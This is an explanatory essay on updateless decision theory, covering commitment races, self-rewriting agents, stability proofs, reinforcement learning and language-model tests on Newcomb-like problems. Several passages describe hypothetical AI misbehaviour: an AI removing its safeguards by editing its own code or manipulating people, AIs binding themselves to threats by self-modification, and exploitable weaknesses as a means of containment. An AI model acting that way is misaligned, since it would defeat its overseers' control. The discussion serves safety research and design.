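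An agent might instead keep its policy until it learns that its prior was inadequate. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin develop this approach in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2023). When a closed-minded agent notices a possibility it had overlooked, it ignores it and carries on with its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

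Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other by driving on. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. He can predict her perfectly, and she assumes that he will respond in his own interest. Her best policy is always to dare, because he will foresee this and swerve. But then she sees him dare, and for the first time it occurs to her that he may be crazy and would dare whatever she did. If c is the prior probability of craziness that she now thinks she should have had, her policies are worth:

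V(always dare) = −10c.

V(swerve if he dares) = −1.

An open-minded Alice swerves if c is above 10%. If c is 50%, she expects −1, the same as a CDT agent that swerves whenever the other driver dares. A closed-minded Alice keeps daring and expects −5, so by the revised prior she does worse than the CDT agent.

Being open-minded leaves Alice with somewhat less protection against exploitation. A sane driver can foresee that if he dares, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1. If she were closed-minded, he would swerve and she would get 0. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality. An open-minded agent also loses the guarantee that it will carry out its original plan, which was one of the attractions of being updateless.

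The approach doesn't specify what the revised prior should be, and that choice affects what the agent does. If Alice settles on 5% for c, for example, she keeps daring. Thinking of new possibilities also doesn't help an agent that had already thought of the right hypothesis but given it the wrong weight, such as the agent with a 50% prior for a coin that almost never lands heads. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original authors explained that they also meant to allow revisions based on reflecting on how to set priors.

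Demski relies on this second kind of revision. Suppose we want an AI to use the human prior, and we have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe according to the other. We would want the AI to find out which was right and update on the answer, rather than act forever on an even mixture of the two. He thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

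This would allow the agent with the trick coin to stop paying once it discovered that 50% had been an unreasonable prior. But it is hard to say what counts as such a discovery. Seeing a coin land tails doesn't show that it was unreasonable to think it fair. If an agent treated every disappointing observation as evidence that its prior was unreasonable, it would in effect be an updating agent. Demski thinks some condition separates the cases where an agent should update from those where it shouldn't, but he doesn't claim to have found it.

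### Committing in Chicken

Chicken also shows how an updateless agent can lose because of what other agents are like. Let the payoffs now be larger:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −10 |
| Go straight | +10 | −100 |

An updateless agent can commit to going straight and let the other driver see this. A CDT agent watches what the other driver does and responds, so it swerves if the other is committed. Suppose the other driver is flexible with probability y and yields to a visible commitment. Otherwise, it has committed to going straight regardless. A flexible driver that faces the CDT agent can foresee that it will swerve, so it goes straight too. The two approaches are then worth:

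V(commit) = 10y − 100(1 − y) = 110y − 100.

V(respond) = −10.

Committing is better if y is above 9/11, or about 82%. If flexible drivers swerved when they met a responder, the responder would get 0 from them, and committing would be better only if y were above 90%.

Suppose two updateless agents meet, and each starts out 95% confident that the other is flexible. Each therefore expects to gain 4.5 by committing. Both commit, and each loses 100. A CDT agent in place of either would have swerved and lost 10. Although each updateless agent chose the best policy by its own prior, it did worse than a CDT agent would have, both in the outcome and in expected value given what the other driver is actually like.

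Their mistake differs from a mistake about a coin because the right value of y depends on how many other agents reason as they do. Suppose a fraction c of drivers commit, and the rest respond and swerve when they meet each other. A committed driver averages 10 − 110c and a responder averages −10c, so committing does better only while fewer than 10% of drivers commit. If the population settled at 10%, everyone would average −1, whereas a population of only responders would average 0.

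The crash also requires each agent to think the other may choose differently. Two exact copies that knew they were copies would swerve, because they would be comparing only −100 for both committing with 0 for both swerving.

### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that such situations encourage agents to commit before they have thought enough. He focuses on agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the threats or offers they face arose. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in and give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them meet, the first to commit can therefore control the other.

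An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time. An agent gives in to the commitments it knows about when it makes its own, so it can lose by learning about the other agent too soon. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which gives these agents a reason to do it early. But the earlier an agent becomes updateless, the less it knows about what it is committing to.

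In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution to decide what is fair, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they are dividing $10 and the first agent can use at most $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent $3.33 and the second $6.67. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to $11.67. Each then regards its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying, which it has committed to punish.

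Kokotajlo answers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee the danger by saying that everyone would benefit from waiting and learning more, but each agent gains by committing sooner. He answers the objection that threats that are harmful to carry out are rare among humans by saying that an AI could make itself keep a commitment by altering its own code, and that others might verify the commitment more easily. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he wasn't really able to commit himself.

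Chicken is an example of Soto's trade-off between responding well to information and keeping bargaining power. Flexible drivers can influence the CDT agent because its act depends on theirs. They can't influence an agent that ignores what it learns, but that agent also can't swerve in response to learning that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel. Soto doesn't think an agent can escape this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. Either that decision depends on what the agent has learned, and others can exploit this, or it doesn't, and the agent has chosen from its prior.

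### Whether capable agents would coordinate

Some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents, such as an artificial superintelligence (ASI), to avoid these crashes. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an agent gains no power by being as immovable as a rock. Such an agent is either too stupid to bargain with or was created by a more intelligent being to make demands, in which case others will deal with the creator instead. The post also points out that real agents have more options than swerving and going straight.

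Chicken already allows for a more graduated response. Suppose two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 0 to each on average. One of them refuses and commits to going straight. If the other answers by going straight with probability r, the committed driver gets:

10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r.

This is negative if r is above 1/11, or about 9%. A driver known to respond this way makes refusing the coin toss unprofitable without always crashing. But the policy still does worse than CDT against an opponent that has committed regardless. At r = 1/11, it loses about 18.2 on average, while the CDT agent loses 10.

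Soto doubts that greater intelligence will necessarily solve the problem. A more capable agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Likewise, as agents get better at cooperating, they also get better at finding ways to take a little more than their share. He thinks superintelligences may coordinate easily in practice, but that this depends on the beliefs they start with.

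Agents that have already made incompatible commitments might still agree to make the clash less harmful. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes that would leave every party better off than their original strategies would. For example, two committed drivers could agree to toss a coin whenever they would otherwise crash, and the loser would swerve. Each would then average 0 in those cases instead of −100, provided the agreement didn't make them commit more often.

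The drivers might still disagree about how to weight the coin. If it favoured one driver 60% of the time, that driver would average +2 and the other −2, and both would still prefer this to crashing. The agenda acknowledges that parties who would all gain from some improvement may prefer different ones, and that they could end up with none if they can't agree. It cites conditions that DiGiovanni and colleagues found in 2024 under which all the agents prefer the same improvement, and it plans to study what could prevent agents from making such agreements at all.

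## Choosing how updateless to make an artificial agent

The designer of an artificial agent can choose how it treats the dependence between its choices and other events, and when, if ever, it stops updating. Four designs are worth comparing: CDT and updating EDT, which update on everything they observe, and two forms of updateless EDT.

Updateless EDT from construction: the agent ranks policies by a prior that its designers fix before it has observed anything.

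An agent that uses updateless EDT from a later time first updates its beliefs as it learns about the world, then stops updating and ranks policies by the beliefs it has reached.

### What each design is worth

The table gives the ex ante value of each design in problems from the earlier sections. In the last column, the agent stops updating after it learns the rules of the problem but before it observes anything within it. The bottom row uses the true odds, and the other rows use the prior stated in the problem.

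| Problem | CDT | Updating EDT | Updateless from construction | Updateless from a later time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor right 99% of the time | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparent boxes, predictor right 99% of the time | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $990,010 |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | $0 | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
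| Termite letter, 1% chance of termites | −$10,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Calculator bet, 1,000 copies | $0 | −$4,505 | $0 | $0 |
| Coloured rooms | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Three-way draw | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 (−$3 if it already knows "not C") |
| Counterfactual mugging, prior of 50% for heads, true chance 0.1% | $0 | $0 | −$89.90 | $0 |

Replacing CDT with updating EDT gains $979,000 in Newcomb's problem, but it loses $990 on the termite letter, $4,505 on the calculator bet and 3 in the coloured rooms. Adding evidential reasoning without removing the ordinary update can therefore leave an agent worse off than CDT would. An updateless CDT agent avoids those three losses because it refuses to pay after the letter and declines both bets. It also pays in counterfactual mugging if the predictor makes its forecast from the finished program, but it still defects against its twin. If a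 designer wants both changes but can make only one at a time, these cases favour removing the update first.

The values in the last column depend on when the agent stops updating. If it stops only after reading the termite letter, it pays the sender, because the letter is already part of the beliefs it uses to rank policies. It then does no better than an EDT agent that updates.

CDT also has losses that the table leaves out. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a game in which a predictor puts −$1 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to pick and $3 in the other. A CDT agent that gives itself a probability p of picking box A values box A at $3 − $4p and box B at $4p − $1, so at least one box always looks worth $1 or more. It therefore keeps playing and, if the predictor is perfect, loses $1 every round. An updating EDT agent expects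 to lose $1 whichever box it picks, so it declines to play.

Casper judges decision theories by whether a utility maximiser would commit to using them, so he counts CDT, EDT and ordinary updating as weaknesses. But he thinks some such weaknesses, which rarely matter in normal use, could help people contain a very capable system. A designer worried about control may therefore not want the design with the highest values in the table.

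### What an updating agent would turn itself into

An agent that can rewrite its own program may not keep the design it was given. Decision theorists use "son of X" for the agent that X would turn itself into.

Suppose an updating agent expects two counterfactual muggings with the usual payoffs. The first coin landed tails yesterday and the predictor is about to ask for $100. The second coin will land tomorrow, and the predictor will forecast the agent's behaviour from whatever program it has then. If the agent rewrites itself today, it compares policies by today's beliefs:

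Pay for both coins: −$100 + $4,950 = $4,850.

Pay only for tomorrow's coin: $4,950.

The updating agent writes a program that pays for tomorrow's coin but refuses to pay for yesterday's, which the agent already knows landed tails. Under the prior held before either toss, paying for both coins had an expected value of $9,900, which is $4,950 more than the new program's. A program written by an updating agent is updateless about what it will observe later, but it keeps every update the agent has already made.

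The same reasoning applies to calculation. An agent that expects to gain computing power can choose now which program its more powerful successor will run. The successor is then logically updateless about the results of harder calculations, because it follows a policy that the weaker agent chose before being able to do them.

This gives designers a way to get an updateless agent without writing one, but the result is hard to inspect because they must work out what X would write, and then what that program would do. They could reasonably reply that if they trust X's other decisions, they should trust this one too, but the table gives reasons not to trust an updating EDT agent with every decision.

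### Why the son of EDT isn't updateless EDT

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent that rewrites itself wouldn't become an updateless EDT agent, at least when nobody can predict or observe anyone else's choices.

In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy an updateless EDT agent or a program that always defects. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike.

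Her updateless agent would cooperate, because it would value cooperating at −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = +$4 and defecting at about $0. But Alice's choice of successor gives her no evidence about which successor Bob deploys or what it does. She therefore deploys the defecting program, which saves her $1 whatever she expects to receive from Bob's side.

The updateless agent cooperates because its choice is correlated with its counterpart's. Alice doesn't share that correlation, so she has no reason to want her successor to act on it. Finnveden concludes that the son of EDT, the agent that an EDT agent would rewrite itself into, would try to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with at the time of the rewrite. He notes that the updateless agent would be a much better choice if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed.

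The successor would also want evidence about its parent's correlations. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. They consider it equally likely that paying raises the chance that the other pays by 50 or by 10 percentage points, and evidence that costs almost nothing would tell them which. Paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 in the first case and 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 in the second. Paying regardless loses 10 cents on average, while checking the evidence first and paying only in the first case gains 25 cents on average, minus the cost of checking.

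The result is stranger when influence runs only one way. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. If she sends it to Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, whose choice is evidence about his. If this evidence increases the probability that Bob sends Alice money by 50 percentage points, her expected gain from sending money to Carol is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

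Now suppose each link in the circle has an even chance of being complete or absent, and that it costs 10 cents to check one link:

Check whether Alice influences Bob, and pay Carol only if she does: 0.25 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = +$0.15.

Check whether Carol influences Alice, and pay Carol only if she does: 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = +$0.90.

Alice does better by investigating who can influence her than by investigating whom she can influence. If she investigates whom she can influence, Bob probably does the same, and then he pays her only if he finds that he can influence Carol. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it.

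In this investigation, the successor must not take Alice's actual choice as given. If it does, nobody else's choice can be evidence about hers, so everyone's influence on her drops to zero and the reasons for cooperating disappear. Finnveden thinks the successor can safely use any evidence that Alice's choice didn't cause. All of this depends on his assumption that nobody predicts anyone, so it doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging or the termite letter.

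### Wyeth's argument for letting agents learn first

In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Cole Wyeth argues against making an agent updateless from construction. He uses a variant of counterfactual mugging in which nobody has to hand over money. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it offers the agent $10. On heads it pays $1,000, but only if the agent would have turned down the $10 on tails. With a fair coin, the policies are worth:

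V(turn down the $10) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

V(take the $10) = 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5.

An agent that hears of the offer before the toss would rewrite itself to turn down the $10. If it already knows that the coin landed tails when it hears of the offer, Wyeth thinks its best option seems to be to take the money. His argument about design then runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers want an agent that does well in the actual world.
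2. When they build it, they already know a great deal about that world that its prior leaves out.
3. An agent that is updateless from construction will give up value in the actual world for gains in worlds that its designers know aren't theirs.
4. Learning doesn't stop this, because the agent goes on ranking policies by its original prior.
5. Designers should therefore build agents that update at least until they know what the designers know.

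Wyeth considers agents that start with something like the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable world and more to simpler ones. Such an agent might make sacrifices for a vast number of worlds. If these sacrifices weaken it, he expects less updateless rivals to overtake it. If it becomes powerful anyway, he regards that as a failure of alignment, because people are made worse off by bargains with worlds they don't believe in.

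In his example, let h be the designers' probability, when they build the agent, that the coin landed heads. By their beliefs, turning down the $10 is worth $1,000 × h and taking it is worth $10 × (1 − h), so they want the agent to take it if h is below 1/101, or about 1%. An agent with a fixed prior of 50% turns it down whatever h is. If the agent's prior matched the designers' beliefs, they would not object to its being updateless from the start. The argument is therefore about whose beliefs the agent uses, and Wyeth accepts this when he says he would object less if the agent's prior were close enough to ours.

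How much an agent loses by starting with a cruder prior depends on what other parties respond to. An updateless agent can still learn a coin's bias from earlier tosses if the reward depends only on what it would do after seeing those particular tosses. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a counterfactual mugging in which the agent pays $10 on one side of the coin to get $100 on the other. The coin's bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. The reward depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, not just the ones it saw. An updateless agent always pays, however lopsided the tosses were, because paying after any given sequence of tosses adds $50 times that sequence's probability to the expected reward and at most $10 times that probability to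 the expected cost.

Wyeth's third premise requires situations like this one, where what the agent does after one body of evidence affects its payoffs after another. He admits that such trades may not be available in practice, and thinks the real world contains essentially no Newcomb-like problems for humans. If such problems are also rare for AIs, an updateless agent would sacrifice little for other worlds, and an updating agent would also lose little.

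The argument also gives a reason not to update for too long. Suppose neither the designers nor the agent knows how the coin will land. By the designers' beliefs, an agent that stops updating before the toss is worth $500, and one that waits until it sees the result is worth $5. Finnveden describes a similar problem for two parties that each have a 50% chance of becoming powerful. Both may gain from agreeing that whoever succeeds will help the other, but once the winner knows it has won, it has no reason to make the deal. By the designers' beliefs, the best time for the agent to stop updating is when it knows what they know. An agent that keeps updating until it knows much more than they do, as Wyeth's "at least" allows, gives up some bargains its designers would have wanted.

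### Whether stability favours updatelessness from the start

The main argument for building an updateless agent is that an updating agent will want to stop updating as soon as it can. Designers who know this might as well build the updateless agent themselves. They would then not have to depend on the agent rewriting itself in a way they can't fully predict.

Demski and colleagues treat stability as a safety problem, because an AI that starts out with safeguards may later have a reason to remove them, by editing itself or by manipulating people. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, and they look for conditions under which updateless agents tile.

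Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For every policy that includes rewriting the agent's program, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. The two policies therefore have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

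The proof is sound, but its assumption already contains much of its conclusion. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its choices in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They want results for agents that can't foresee exactly what they will decide. They prove one for an agent that chooses one act at a time, but only if each rewriting changes a single later act, the agent expects its separate choices to fit together, and it can estimate how good its best later choice will be. They compare the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

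Finnveden's example violates the fairness assumption. Alice's updateless successor and a successor she had programmed to cooperate would behave identically, but only the updateless agent's decision is evidence about what Bob's successor will do. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* uses this analysis to argue that even an updateless EDT agent would rewrite itself, because its later choices may correlate with different agents than its present ones do. For example, the commenter says, a human deciding how to program an AI probably resembles other humans, while a superintelligence making the same decision a thousand years later probably resembles other superintelligences.

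Demski replied that every stability theorem needs some assumption, and he would expect to need one that rules out this case. He treats such theorems as checks that a decision theory behaves sensibly in easy cases. The commenter agreed that the assumption would be enough but thought it too strong to rely on in practice. The stability argument therefore supports building an updateless agent only if its decision to adopt a policy and its later decisions to follow that policy have the same correlations.

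Wyeth concedes that capable agents would want to stop updating, but he sees no strong reason for them to undo the updates they have already made. An agent that learns first and then rewrites itself keeps its knowledge of the actual world, whereas one built updateless never uses that knowledge to rank its policies. To stop an agent from rewriting itself too early, he suggests that designers either deny it access to its own code until it reaches roughly human intelligence or build it so that it doesn't want to make such changes, perhaps by having it trust only its designers to modify it. The first option leaves an agent that would change itself if it could, which Wyeth thinks is acceptable for the early period.

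If several developers are building agents, the commitment races between those agents could start among the developers, since each has an incentive to make its AI commit first.

### Which prior to build in

Demski argues for giving an AI some updatelessness because people would want it to keep certain bargains. In the dialogue at the end of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he and an imagined opponent suppose that designers know exactly what humans value and only have to choose the AI's prior. The opponent proposes the human prior. A broader prior would make the AI sacrifice human interests to worlds that people don't believe in. An AI whose prior included too much knowledge, or that updated on everything, would turn down trade-offs that people would endorse.

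Demski accepts these aims, but because nobody can yet write the human prior down, he favours open-minded updatelessness over a prior fixed for good.

A numerical case shows what is at stake. Suppose the designers can't tell whether people would endorse a 50% or a 0.1% chance of heads in counterfactual mugging, so they give the AI an even mixture of the two. It then gives heads a 25.05% chance and values paying at:

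0.2505 × $10,000 − 0.7495 × $100 = +$2,430.05.

The AI later learns that people endorse a prior of 0.1% for heads, which would make the expected value of paying −$89.90. If it treats this as information about people and not about the coin, its own prior for heads stays at 25.05% and it still pays. To refuse, it must replace the prior it uses to rank policies.

Wyeth and Demski disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both want the AI to learn before it fixes the beliefs it will use, and to keep some bargains afterwards. Wyeth wants it to learn about the world in general until it knows as much as its designers, while Demski wants it to revise its prior when it learns which prior is right.

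### What reinforcement learning produces

Developers mostly train current AI systems rather than write a decision theory into them. The training often uses reinforcement learning, which makes acts that lead to high rewards more frequent.

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times. It tracks the average reward from each act, usually picks the act with the higher average, and sometimes picks at random. If the predictor knows how often the learner one-boxes but can't foresee its random choices, the contents of the opaque box don't depend on which act the learner tries. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more at every stage, so the learner does it more often. The predictor begins to leave the opaque box empty, and the learner ends up with about $1,000 a round, just as a CDT agent would.

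If the predictor foresees each act, including the random ones, with 99% accuracy, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The same learner then one-boxes, as an EDT agent would. The outcome depends on whether the predictor responds to the learner's general policy or to its individual acts.

In 2021 James Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each act in problems where rewards can depend on the learner's policy. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a policy whose acts are all optimal given that it follows that policy. One-boxing fails this test, because two-boxing would earn more while the predictor still expected one-boxing. They also showed that in some problems the learner never settles on any policy.

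Simple training of this kind doesn't produce updatelessness either. Suppose a learner pays with probability p in repeated counterfactual muggings. Its expected gain is $4,950p per round, so always paying would be best. But the learner chooses only on tails, where paying loses $100. The $10,000 comes in heads rounds, where the learner makes no choice, so training doesn't credit that money to paying, and p falls. If the predictor instead runs the learner's program on heads, and training counts that run as one of the learner's choices, paying earns an average of $4,950 per choice and p rises. This matches the result that CDT with SIA can support the best policy when the predictor uses copies.

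These calculations describe simple learners in artificial games. Language models also learn from a huge amount of human writing, including philosophy, before reinforcement learning, so researchers have to test them directly.

### Tests of language models

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions have an agreed answer and test whether a model understands the problem, while others ask for its view on points on which decision theorists disagree. More capable models tended to express views more favourable to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

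Kundu and colleagues themselves tested what models do when they know how similar they are to another player. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, and recorded ten choices at each step. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The scores had very different effects:

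| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score, even 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and fell back to 0% at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

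The models' written reasoning partly explains these results. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, which is the causal argument for defecting. Others treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. Most of these models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, whatever they themselves chose. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma and a score of s, cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75%.

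Another model sorted the written reasons into 17 types. Concern for one's own payoff was common at every score, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. Arguments that similar players will reason alike became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of responses. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have done so mostly because they expected it to raise their own payoff, as an EDT agent does, and only rarely to help the other player.

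Other results fit EDT less well. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were pure noise. Some models cooperated much less when the same information was worded in terms of differences instead of similarities. An agent that used the score only as evidence would respond to how reliable it was, not to its wording.

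The experiment can't distinguish updating EDT from updateless EDT. The players observe nothing that an updateless agent would ignore when ranking policies, so both kinds of EDT agent cooperate with a sufficiently similar player. A preference for EDT over CDT also doesn't show whether an agent is updateless. If more capable models lean towards EDT but still update in the ordinary way, they will cooperate more with their copies but will also be vulnerable to the termite letter and the calculator bet.

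A test could separate the designs by combining Newcomb's problem with the termite letter. A CDT agent takes both boxes and refuses to pay, an updating EDT agent takes one box and pays, and an updateless EDT agent takes one box and refuses to pay. Because models may have read the standard answers to both puzzles, the test would need unfamiliar stories with the same structure, and the model's choices would have to affect its score. The test would also need to vary the payoffs. If paying after the letter had the higher expected value under its prior, an updateless EDT agent should pay, while a model that had only memorised the usual answer would still refuse.
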